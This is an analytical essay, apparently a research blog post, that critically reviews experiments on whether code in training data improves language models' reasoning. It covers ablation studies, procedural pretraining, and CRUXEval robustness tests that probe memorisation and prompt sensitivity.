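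Relative figures can make small changes look large. Aryabumi and colleagues also report a 42% relative gain on GSM8K between a model trained without code and one trained with it at every stage. The scores were 2.9% and 4.12%, a difference of about one problem in 80.

Petty and colleagues ran both the competitive and the additive experiment, and for some tests they also ran the control with added text. They trained five copies of each model. Each copy had 374 million parameters and trained on between 132 and 264 billion tokens. For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how performance changes with the share of code.

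The clearest benefit of code was in translating English sentences into a logical notation. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes a formula in which "eat" has the hedgehog as its agent and the cake as its theme. On the harder sentences, which put familiar grammatical structures in new positions, the fitted lines predict an accuracy of about 24% for a model whose training data was half code, and about 15% for a text-only model trained on the same number of tokens.

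Petty and colleagues found that training on code made models better at giving each word its correct role, but made little difference to whether the brackets in the models' formulas balanced. This counts against the idea that models learn only the surface form of code. The task was to translate sentences into logic, though, which doesn't involve drawing any conclusions from them.

Code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic. On problems with five-digit numbers, the fitted lines predict that going from no code to half code raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the additive experiment and about 6 in the competitive one. The additive models with half code had trained for twice as long as those with none, which may explain much of the difference. In the competitive experiment, accuracy peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then tended to fall.

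Several tasks got worse:

- **Turning active sentences into passive ones.** Accuracy fell in both experiments. In the additive one the models had lost no text, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Text-only models also got somewhat worse with longer training, but they stayed ahead.
- **General knowledge and word parts.** Models with more code did worse on questions such as how many legs a horse has, and on identifying what a group of related words has in common.
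- **Reasoning about fantasy situations.** In one question, you have sold your soul to the devil, but the post office has lost the package containing it, and the model has to work out whether the devil controls your soul. Accuracy fell slightly with more code. These are yes-or-no questions and the models got only about 55% right to begin with, so I wouldn't read much into it.

Across a broad collection of tasks, code in the training data increased the spread of the effects and made the largest improvements larger, but its effect on the average task was not statistically significant.

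### Separating code from writing about code

These experiments used broad definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues included web page markup and Markdown, a simple format for documents that are often mostly prose. Petty and colleagues kept the comments in their code data, and suggest that code paired with English explanations may be important for other tasks. A benefit attributed to code could therefore come from the explanations around it.

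In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (May 2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues tried to separate code from the prose that often accompanies it. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code domain contained only standalone programs and functions, without comments or explanations. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and tutorials in the mixed domain.

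They then trained one model on everything and another on everything except standalone code, with the same total number of tokens. Both models kept the mixed domain, so the comparison measures only what standalone code adds. Both were probably trained on only part of the corpus, because the training run they describe has 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, and covering 10 trillion tokens would require sequences about 200,000 tokens long.

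On mathematics, the model with standalone code scored 14.38% lower on average than the one without it. Its score was 0.4% higher on GSM8K, but 22.64% lower on MATH, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad-level problems), and 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math.

These percentages must be relative. A fall of 71.53 points on Minerva-Math would require a score above 71% without code, and the smaller models for which Zhao and colleagues give actual scores got between 7% and 18%. Two of these smaller models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their components, and two are ordinary "dense" models. Their scores show the size of the effect more clearly (MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH):

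| Model | GSM8K with code | GSM8K without | MATH500 with code | MATH500 without | OlympiadBench with code | OlympiadBench without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 | 56.5 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 | 49.7 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0 | 29.6 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

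All four models scored 3 to 7 points higher on MATH500 without standalone code, but they scored higher on OlympiadBench with it. The OlympiadBench result is the reverse of the main model's. Zhao and colleagues say their conclusions hold across sizes and architectures, which is fair for MATH500 but not for OlympiadBench. The scores have no error bars, and I would put little weight on the 47% figure.

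Even the MATH result doesn't show that code damages reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they gave its share of the training to the other domains, including mathematics, in proportion to their size. If the data was 20% code and 10% mathematics, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics to 10/80, or 12.5%, so the model would train on a quarter more mathematics. That would very likely help with mathematics problems.

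Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a trade-off under a fixed budget. They also tried removing mathematics instead of code. The main model scored 17.3% lower on a test of predicting what programs do when its training data included mathematics, though the four smaller models scored higher. Few people would conclude from this that mathematics damages reasoning. An experiment that added standalone code to the same mathematics and text would be much more informative about whether code does harm.

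The study does show that standalone code was less useful for MATH-style problems than the mixture of ordinary web pages, books and a bit of extra mathematics that replaced it. This is a real problem for the popular claim, because if code were especially good for teaching general reasoning, one would expect it to do better in that comparison.

### Mathematics laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the useful part of the training data was text that sets out its reasoning in explicit steps. To find such text, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary writing, and ran it on their mathematics data. It picked out documents that contained no code but were organised like it. One contains the problem of finding the whole numbers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1, followed by a solution with labelled steps that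 set up the problem, simplify it and narrow down the possible answers.

The researchers replaced part of the ordinary mathematics in the training data with these documents, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% in relative terms. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and by about 1% on programming.

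This is a cleaner comparison than the one with code, because the share of mathematics didn't change. But the selected documents were about five times as long as those in the original MATH data, used more symbols and had more steps per derivation (4.4 against 3.4). Any of these differences might explain the result. The classifier also used only form, so it could not distinguish a valid derivation from an invalid one with the same layout.

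*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (November 2026) supports the broader idea that worked reasoning is valuable in training. In one experiment, models had to follow a chain of relationships between people and name the person at the end. Models trained on a mixture of single facts and worked-through chains did better on new chains than models trained on either kind alone. The task involved no code, so code can't be necessary for the effect.

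### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup as code, and Zhao and colleagues kept the mixed material in the training data for both of their models. If the explanations around code are what helps, we would expect both results. But the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that the explanations help.

The measured effect of code also depends on how much data of each kind the models get. Ma and colleagues gave the model with code more data in total, which favours code. Zhao and colleagues gave the model without code more mathematics and then tested it on mathematics, which favours leaving code out. DeepSeek gave its models the same amount of mathematics whether they started with code or with general text, and starting with code raised scores by 1 to 3 points.

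The effect of scale is less clear. Most of these models had under 3 billion parameters, and many scored so low on the harder tests that a small change in score could be a large percentage change. DeepSeek's explanation for its mixed run suggests that interference should fade as models grow, but among Zhao and colleagues' dense models, the gap on MATH500 was larger at 5 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on models as large as the leading commercial ones, so extrapolating to them is mostly guesswork.

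The choice of benchmark may matter most. Within single studies, training on code helped with arithmetic and hurt general knowledge, or made no difference to easy word problems and a large difference to hard ones. An average of such results therefore depends on which tests it includes.

No other group appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' experiment as of early December 2026. The closest later study is by Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, from July. They started from a standard formula for predicting a model's error:

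L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. Hamidieh and colleagues modified the formula to let a pair of domains count as extra tokens if a model had trained on both. They fitted the modified formula to 52 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, including some from *DataDecide* (2025), a set of controlled training runs in which some models were trained without code. The fit gave code and mathematics one of the largest positive interactions, as if each made the other more valuable.

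Hamidieh and colleagues measured something different from Zhao and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Hamidieh and colleagues did not separate standalone code from mixed material, and their strongest results were for programming tests. They also describe the interactions as associations that don't establish cause. However, when they trained models on mixtures that their formula predicted would be good or bad, the formula's ranking of the mixtures proved correct.

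*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence. After pretraining Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, its developers tried four training mixtures of 10 billion tokens each. The mixture with extra code was the only one that improved every benchmark, and they adopted it. However, the model had seen little code or mathematics in pretraining, so it had more to gain than most models would.

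### How little of this is deduction

Very few of the tests in these studies require working out what follows from given premises. The 11 "reasoning" benchmarks that Aryabumi and colleagues used include choosing a plausible ending for a story, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and answering questions about science and social situations. Perhaps one of them, a small test of whether a passage supports a statement, resembles deduction. Zhao and colleagues' "comprehensive reasoning" category includes tests of physical common sense and likely continuations of everyday scenes. A model can improve on tests like these by learning more about what usually happens.

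Mathematics problems are a closer test of reasoning, since solving one from MATH normally takes several inferences. But only the final answers are scored, and a model may do better because it has learned more facts and standard techniques or makes fewer arithmetic errors. The other possible tests of reasoning are Ma and colleagues' 22 logic questions, their two inference tests, and Petty and colleagues' fantasy questions. On all of these, the effects of code were tiny or the models were close to guessing.

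A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would take matched models, trained with and without code, and have them judge arguments that are valid but implausible or invalid but plausible, such as the ones about Socrates the horse.

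## Finding which property of code produces the gain

When training on code helps, the logic in the code is only one possible cause. The model may learn rules of inference from it. It may learn skills that are useful in any structured text, such as tracking which brackets are still open. Or it may benefit from the explanations around code, which often work through problems one step at a time. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by damaging the code, replacing it with artificial data, and keeping the programs but changing what the model has to predict. If the gain comes from logical content, destroying that content should remove the gain.

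### Damaging the code

Waheed and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with 3,331 fine-tuning experiments. They built two datasets, each with 120,000 instructions and responses, one in ordinary language and one in code. The datasets have the same format but different questions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the code in ten programming languages. The researchers then made 13 altered versions of the code dataset and used these versions to fine-tune models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

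They illustrate the changes on a short Python program that deletes the vowels from a word and puts a full stop before each remaining letter, so "Apple" becomes ".p.p.l". The table shows most of these changes.

| Change | Original | Altered | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all whitespace | `'.' + char.lower()` | `'.'+char.lower()` | Structural |
| Pseudocode | `if char not in vowels` | `IF not vowel THEN append '.'+lowercase` | Structural |
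| Flowchart | `if char not in vowels` | `[Read char] → {Vowel?} → [Append '.'+lower]` | Structural |
| Numbered steps in prose | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | Append '.' before consonants and convert to lowercase | Structural |
| Imaginary language | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` | Structural |
| Rename variables | `for char in input_string:` | `for var_4 in var_1:` | Semantic |
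| Nonsense keywords | `if char not in vowels:` | `garply i not in baz` | Semantic |
| Comments from other programs | `# Process and print the result` | `// Queue for processing nodes` | Semantic |
| Absurd comments | `# Read input` | `# WARNING: Code may summon aliens` | Semantic |

The remaining versions deleted the comments, shuffled them within a program, improved them, or replaced keywords with unrelated words from other human languages.

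With intact data, a model fine-tuned on code alone or on an equal mixture of code and prose performed best on 64% of the ordinary-language tasks and 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. The 64% is a modest result, since there were only two other conditions, prose alone and no fine-tuning, and the two with code would come first about half the time by chance.

Nearly every change to the code lowered scores. Structural changes did more harm than semantic ones, especially in mathematics and programming. But Waheed and colleagues count pseudocode, flowcharts and numbered steps in prose all as structural changes, and their effects differed widely. Pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code on everything except writing programs, while numbered steps generally did worst. The average for structural changes therefore combines some that did little harm with others that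 did a lot, and it isn't evidence that models need the exact structure of real code.

Code with absurd comments or nonsense keywords also stayed competitive. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models exploit surface regularities that remain after these changes. That may be right, but absurd comments don't change what a program does, so we would also expect this result if the gain came from the program's logic.

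The same problem affects the whole study. Most of the "semantic" changes, such as new comments or variable names, don't affect what a program does. The pseudocode, flowcharts and numbered steps all describe the original procedure correctly. Deleting whitespace and replacing keywords can stop a program from running, but none of the 13 versions consists of programs that run and do the wrong thing. Deleting the word `not` from the example would create such a program, which would keep the vowels and turn "Apple" into ".a.e". If models learned just as much from thousands of programs like that, correct logic could hardly be the source of the gain.

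The differences between programming languages are a further hint that surface form matters, since the same procedure has the same logic in any of them. The differences were mostly small, but Python was often the best language for ordinary-language tasks, perhaps because it looks more like English, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

The models had also seen a lot of code in pretraining, and fine-tuning on damaged code might not undo what they had learned from it. The programming scores need particular caution. Because the smaller models often produced code that wouldn't run, GPT-4o-mini graded the programs from 1 to 10, using scoring guides it had written itself. It had also written the training answers, so a model could gain marks by imitating its style.

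### Training on a single language

Training from scratch avoids the problem of earlier exposure. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...* (2024), Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues trained small models on ten computer languages and three collections of ordinary text, giving each model about 200 million tokens from only one of these sources.

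The main test was Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), in which a model must decide whether some premises prove a hypothesis, disprove it or leave it unknown. The sentences are deliberately odd so that general knowledge doesn't help. In one problem, a premise is that two events together prevent a third, and the hypothesis is that one of them alone prevents it. The correct answer is "unknown", because the other event might not happen.

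After three solved examples in the prompt, the model trained on Python got 34% right and the one trained on Haskell got 35%. The model trained on Wikipedia got 14%, and the two trained on web pages got 0%. The code models did no better than guessing, which would get about a third right because there were three possible answers. The text models did worse because they often failed to give one of the permitted answers. One wrote "CONTAIN" and then kept repeating a phrase from the prompt.

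Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that something in programming languages brings out logical inference, but their scores don't support this. They acknowledge that the scores are near chance and that training on code made models better at answering in the right format. HTML, which describes the layout of web pages and has no loops or conditionals of its own, scored 33%, the same as Python. Java, a full programming language, scored 5%.

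Uchiyama and colleagues also damaged the Python data. Removing the comments lowered the FLD score from 34% to 23%. Shuffling the names of variables and functions as well, so that the parts of a program no longer referred to each other correctly, lowered it to 0%. They infer that the model had been learning semantics from those connections. But replacing each name consistently with a random string, which keeps the connections, also lowered the score to 0%. A score of about a third requires only copying the format of an answer, and perhaps a model needs both familiar words and consistent use of them to learn to do that.

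A further experiment came closer to testing inference. The researchers fine-tuned larger versions of the Python and web-text models on 10,000 FLD problems with proofs, which gave both a chance to learn the format. The web-text model scored 50% and the Python model 34%. On problems with proofs one step deep, the scores were 77% and 53%. These results remove most of the reason to think that code is better preparation for logic than web text, though with one training run for each dataset, they don't establish that web text is better.

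Uchiyama and colleagues also tested whether more deeply nested code is more useful. They sorted Python files by the depth of their syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit inside one another. A tree gets deeper when, for example, a condition sits inside a loop. Models trained on shallow (up to 7 levels), middle (8 to 11) and deep (12 to 20) files scored 35%, 33% and 25% on FLD. The model trained on deep code often produced long blanks, probably because nested Python contains a lot of indentation, so format may also explain most of this result.

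In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how the complexity of code affects reasoning in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured complexity by the length of a program and the number of independent paths through it, which rises with every branch. They fine-tuned each model on code from one of five levels of complexity, or on a mixture of all five. Moderately complex code usually gave the best results on mathematics and general reasoning tests.

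Their main result is that at least one of the five complexity levels beat the mixture in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%), which is the rate expected by chance. If complexity made no difference and the six scores varied at random, the mixture would come first one time in six, so at least one level would beat it 83% of the time.

The results for individual models provide better evidence. In both datasets that Twist and colleagues used, all three Qwen models tended to do best with programs that had about ten paths. But the Llama models tended to get worse as complexity rose, and the Mistral model did best with very simple or very complex code. If complexity matters, the best level seems to depend on the model.

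### Abstract data in place of code

If structure is what helps, the training data needn't be code at all. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, gave models a short warm-up on abstract data, as Shinnick and colleagues did. The sequences, which simple algorithms generated, included:

- **Brackets.** In `([{}])`, each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open.
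- **Sorting.** Given `3 1 2`, the model must write `1 2 3`.
- **Removing duplicates.** Given `1 2 2`, it must write `1 2`.
- **Combining lists.** Given `1 2` and `2 3`, it must write `1 2 3`.
- **Tracking a stack.** In `1 2 3 P`, each number goes on top of a pile and P removes the top one. The model must list what remains from the top down, which is `2 1`.

None of these sequences contains a premise or a conclusion, yet training on them had large effects on very small models. In one task, the model saw 30 markers, each paired with a value, and had to recall the value for a given marker. Accuracy was 11% without the abstract data and 98% after training on brackets. This fits Peter Liu's suggestion about code, since closing a bracket requires finding an earlier symbol. When Jiang and colleagues took the most useful kind of data for each task and shuffled the order of the symbols in each sequence,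 performance fell to about the level of an ordinary model.

However, the benefits were specific to certain tasks. Training a model to combine lists raised its accuracy in multiplication from 43% to 64%, but lowered its accuracy in sorting from 83% to 17%. If abstract data taught a general ability to reason, it probably wouldn't make a model so much worse at putting numbers in order.

Larger models needed very little of this data. A warm-up of about 2 million tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the main training data, made them better at predicting ordinary text, code and mathematics. After the warm-up, a model could reach the usual prediction error with 55% of the usual amount of training data for web text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. Prediction also improved in the largest models tested, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

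The gains on question-answering tests were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on easy science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on choosing how an everyday scene continues.

Jiang and colleagues also investigated where the network stored what it had learned. A transformer contains attention layers, which bring together information from different places in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each place. After the warm-up, the researchers kept one kind of layer and reset the other to random values. In the recall task, a model that had first learned to copy sequences scored 19% with both kinds kept and 99% with only the attention layers kept. In larger models, keeping the attention layers worked better for bare code, while keeping the MLP layers worked better for ordinary text.

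Shuffling the warmed-up parameters within each layer removed most of the benefit, even though it kept their sizes the same, so the warm-up did more than give the parameters a convenient range of sizes. The network had learned something specific, and different parts of what it learned seem to help with code and with prose.

### Pretraining on valid derivations

A model can't learn rules of inference from brackets and sorted lists, but it might learn them from derivations. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 rules, including modus ponens, from three branches of logic and used them to generate formal derivations. Their program works backwards from a conclusion. Given the goal "Q or P", for instance, it may choose the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". It can then find premises for each of these, applying up to ten rules in all.

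The model is given the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and has to predict the next step. Cheng and colleagues also made copies of each derivation with different symbols, so the model couldn't rely on particular letters. After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, they discarded the parts of the network specific to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared the result with models trained first on brackets or on algorithmic tasks like those of Jiang and colleagues, and with models given no symbolic data.

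All the models had 254 million parameters. Their average accuracy on 17 language tasks was:

| First stage of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| No symbolic data | 77.3% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 76.8% |

The model that started with derivations also reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no symbolic data. That reduction is far larger than the 2.5 billion tokens of derivations it was trained on.

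This striking result comes from 17 tasks, such as manipulating strings, changing the forms of words, reading comprehension and combining simple operations, but none tested reasoning in natural language. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training had reached 80%, which may have favoured those models over the ordinary one. They did only one full training run for each condition. The models that started on derivations and on brackets predicted web text equally well, and both were only about 1% better at it than the ordinary model.

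Derivations also differ from brackets in more than validity. To predict the next step, a model has to match symbols across long distances, keep track of several formulas and combine parts of them. Any of these skills could help with language. A useful control would be a set of derivations that look the same but use invalid rules, such as affirming the consequent in place of modus ponens. If training on those helped just as much, validity would not explain the gain.

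The poor result for algorithmic tasks seems to conflict with the gains that Jiang and colleagues found, but the amount of data may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues used over a thousand times as much symbolic data as the 2-million-token warm-up, and Jiang and colleagues had found that more data was not always better.

Cheng and colleagues found that training on derivations made the model's representations more compact, meaning that its internal activity varied along fewer independent directions. The model also lost less accuracy when they removed 40% of its parameters, with a relative drop of 14% compared with 25% for the model trained without symbolic data. A compact network takes less computation to run, but it could be compact without applying any rule of logic.

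### Predicting what programs do

In ordinary training on code, a model learns to predict the next token of a program. In *CODEI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to predict a program's output for a given input, or to find an input that would produce a given output. One of their programs finds the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount. With coins worth 1, 4 and 7 and an amount of 25, the answer is four coins, three 7s and a 4.

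The training answers were chains of thought in ordinary language, written by the model DeepSeek-V2.5. The researchers produced 3.5 million of them from about 450,000 code files. They trained four existing models on this data, then gave them ordinary instruction tuning and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Average scores were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with instruction tuning alone.

The gain is modest, but Li and colleagues varied the training data in ways that help to explain it. These are the average scores for one model with 7 billion parameters:

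| Extra training before instruction tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Raw Python files | 54.8 |
| Given the question, write the program | 54.9 |
| Given the question and program, write the steps | 57.2 |
| Given the question alone, write the steps | 56.8 |
| Random half of the full data | 56.7 |
| Only examples with correct answers (about half) | 56.5 |

Training on raw code or on writing programs barely changed the average score, but training on writing out the steps raised it, and most of that gain remained when the model never saw the program. The programs helped generate the questions, but the model apparently didn't need to read them. As Li and colleagues note, the comparison with writing programs is somewhat unfair because that version had far fewer training examples.

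The steps also didn't have to lead to the right answer. DeepSeek-V2.5 got about half of the predictions wrong, and a model trained without those examples did slightly worse than one trained on a random half of the data. A chain of thought with a wrong answer may contain many valid steps and one mistake, so a model could still learn good inferences from it. But if the gain came from learning to make only valid inferences, the correct examples should be more useful.

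Some of the benefit could have come from imitating a stronger model. To check this, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrite the answers to a general collection of web questions. Training on those answers helped less, so questions about programs do seem to have some advantage.

The results on logic are less encouraging. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver combines clues to work out who has what, the four models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.1 points, and none got more than 15% right. A later paper, *CodeReasoner* (2025), reports that a model trained with this method correctly predicted a program's output 60% of the time, its state partway through (such as the value of a variable) 49% of the time, and its path of execution 41% of the time. The gap suggests that the model sometimes reached the right output without following the program correctly, though the three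 kinds of question may differ in difficulty.

### Habits, worked steps or rules of inference

There is good evidence that models acquire transferable habits, because training on bracket sequences made later learning faster even though the sequences contain no explanations or arguments. Such habits could also explain why raw code did not help the models that Li and colleagues used, since those models had already trained on plenty of code and would already have had the habits. But the clearest benefits were in recalling symbols and predicting text, and a model can do both well without being able to identify which conclusions follow.

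Worked steps are the more likely source of gains on reasoning benchmarks, at least for models that already know a lot of code. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that mathematics set out in explicit steps was more useful than ordinary mathematics. Waheed and colleagues got poor results from numbered steps, but those steps were instructions for writing a program, such as defining a function or checking an input. They didn't work through a particular case, as the coin solution does.

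The case for learned rules of inference is the weakest of the three, mainly because few of the experiments tested for them. Cheng and colleagues trained on valid inferences but didn't measure inference afterwards. Uchiyama and colleagues did measure it, and their code models performed at chance until fine-tuning, when the web-text model overtook the Python one. Much larger models may still learn such rules from code, since none of these experiments used a model with more than 27 billion parameters. A model that had learned a rule should apply it to cases unlike those in its training data, and researchers can test that without knowing what the data contained.

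## Testing with new inputs and rewritten programs

For code, the simplest such test is to show a model a program and an input and ask for the output, without letting it run any code. The program, the input and the rules of the language determine the answer, so working it out is a kind of deduction. Researchers can get the correct answer from an interpreter, so they can score responses exactly and create as many altered versions of a question as they like.

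### One function in three forms

This Python function adds up the numbers in a list that are greater than 2:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 2:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

Given `[1, 5, 3]`, it returns 8. Here is the same function with unhelpful names:

```python
def f(city):
    color = 0
    for index in city:
        if index > 2:
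            color = color + index
    return color
```

The next version keeps the original names but uses a different kind of loop, turns the comparison around and includes a line that never runs:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        if 2 < nums[i]:
            total = total + nums[i]
        if False:
            total = 100
        i = i + 1
    return total
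```

All three return 8 for `[1, 5, 3]`, so asking a model about each of them tests whether its answers are stable. Two versions can be equivalent for some inputs but not others. These three agree on any list of numbers, but the `while` loop version fails on a set because Python can't look up its members by position.

Changing the input is a mild sensitivity test, since the answer should usually change but the rules stay the same. For `[1, 5, 2]` the answer changes to 5, but for `[2, 5, 3]` it is still 8, so a model that had only remembered the original answer would get it right. It therefore helps to try several new inputs for each program.

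### New inputs for CRUXEval

Many of these studies start from *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the resulting output. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions and inputs. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the benchmark leaves out functions that need complex arithmetic or many steps, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from an arithmetic mistake. In January 2024, GPT-4 with a chain of thought had the best result on predicting outputs, 81%.

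Leading models now score about 99%. To find out what such a score is worth, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, made new inputs by changing the published ones while keeping their types, so that a number became another number, for example. They ran the functions to get the correct outputs and kept the 684 functions for which they had ten different new inputs that caused no error. They tested 14 models, including these four:

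| Model | Published inputs | New inputs | Programs with all ten new inputs correct | Same, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% | 10% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25% | 65.06% | 33.48% | 1% |

On the published inputs, nobody could have told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro apart. On the new ones they were almost 20 points apart.

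The share of programs with all ten inputs correct is the measure that Spiess and colleagues introduce. Write c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. For N programs, the share is

(1/N) Σ c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀

where the sum runs over the programs. A single wrong answer makes the product zero, so the program doesn't count. The idea is that someone who understands a program should be right about it whatever the input. The share tends to fall as the number of inputs rises, so it is only comparable between tests that use the same number.

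The last column of the table is calculated from the scores on new inputs. If GPT-5.2 had a 79.61% chance of being right on each input, independently of its other answers, it would get all ten inputs right with probability 0.7961¹⁰, or about 10%. It would then have a perfect score on about 70 of the 684 programs, but it had one on 384. Its errors were therefore concentrated in the other 300 programs, where it got between four and five of the ten inputs wrong on average.

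An accuracy of 80% therefore describes GPT-5.2's performance poorly. The model got all ten new inputs right on more than half of the programs, but was right only slightly more than half the time on the rest. Those programs may have been harder to trace, or the model may have misread them. Counting the programs on which a model got all ten inputs right also separates models with similar averages. Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B and Nemotron 7B got 42% and 43% of the new inputs right, but Qwen got all ten right on 17% of programs and Nemotron on only 4%.

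### Settings, prompts and remembered answers

GPT-5.2's drop from 99% to 80% looks like a sign of memorisation. CRUXEval had been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, so GPT-5.2's training data may well have included the published questions and answers. It couldn't have included the answers for the new inputs, which Spiess and colleagues generated later. The new inputs don't seem to have been harder, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did about as well on them as on the old ones.

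However, the models ran with different reasoning settings, because Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults, as many developers do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.2, so the model answers without first producing a chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" for Gemini 3 Pro, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists "medium" for OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.1, which include GPT-5 Nano.

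The difference in settings probably explains why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat the flagship GPT-5.2 by 17 points on new inputs. This is a simpler explanation than the one Spiess and colleagues suggest, which is that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting.

The test also used the original CRUXEval prompt, which includes the instruction "Do NOT output any extra information", so GPT-5.2 could not make up for the missing chain of thought by writing out steps in its answer. For this setting, OpenAI instead recommends encouraging the model to think or outline its steps first.

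The same prompt also hid GPT-5.2's ability to predict exceptions, Python's term for errors that occur while a program runs. In the example above, `f([4, "a"])` raises a `TypeError` because Python can't compare text with a number. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 cases in which an input stopped the program with an exception, and GPT-5.2 named the right exception in only 14.77% of them. But the prompt asked for an output value and didn't mention exceptions. When the researchers added an instruction to name any exception, along with an example, the score rose to 80.58%.

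Predicting exceptions indiscriminately can't explain most of the improvement, though it could have helped somewhat because all 834 cases raise one. Always answering `TypeError`, the most common exception, would have scored only about 43%. When GPT-5.2 was given a similar prompt for inputs that run normally, it wrongly predicted an exception in only about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. The original errors look like performance failures in a competent system, since changing the prompt removed most of them.

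That similar prompt, which also told the model to keep track of types, lowered GPT-5.2's score on the ordinary questions with published inputs from 99.12% to 76.17%. Its score on new inputs fell only slightly, from 79.61% to 75.98%, so the gap between the two almost vanished. The functions, inputs and correct outputs were the same, and only the instructions and one of the examples had changed. GPT-5.2 also scored 76.40% when the researchers restructured the published functions and 75.75% when they renamed the variables. It reached 99% only when the whole question matched the published version, and scored between about 76% and 80% after any of these changes.

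Word-for-word memorisation would produce this pattern, although it would be surprising for recall to fail when only the instructions change. The pattern would also appear if the original run had differed from the others, for instance if GPT-5.2 had used a chain of thought only in that run, but Spiess and colleagues describe no such difference. Repeating every condition with reasoning switched on and off would help show which explanation is right. Until then, 76% to 80% is a better estimate than 99% of how well GPT-5.2 predicts outputs without a chain of thought. The study provides little evidence of how well it does with one.

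### Rewritten programs and misleading comments

In the rewriting experiment, Spiess and colleagues changed loops, swapped operands and blocks of code, and inserted lines that never run. Separately, they replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones from 50 popular Python projects. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99.2% to 95.8% on the restructured functions and to 98.4% on the renamed ones. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 97.2% to 87.9% and 93.9%, respectively. Most of the smaller open models lost a few points at most.

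GPT-5 Nano's nine-point drop on restructured functions is hard to attribute to memorised answers, because the model handled new inputs almost perfectly. Restructured programs keep the same meaning but are often longer and harder to follow, for people too, so a small drop on this test isn't strong evidence of a shortcut.

Other rewrites show which shortcut a model is using. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from programs that people had written for coding problems. When models answered directly, replacing the names of functions and variables with generic ones lowered their scores by 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on the human-written programs. CRUXEval's functions are already called `f`, but the human-written programs have meaningful function names. A model that sees a function named `count_vowels` can often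 guess the output without following the code.

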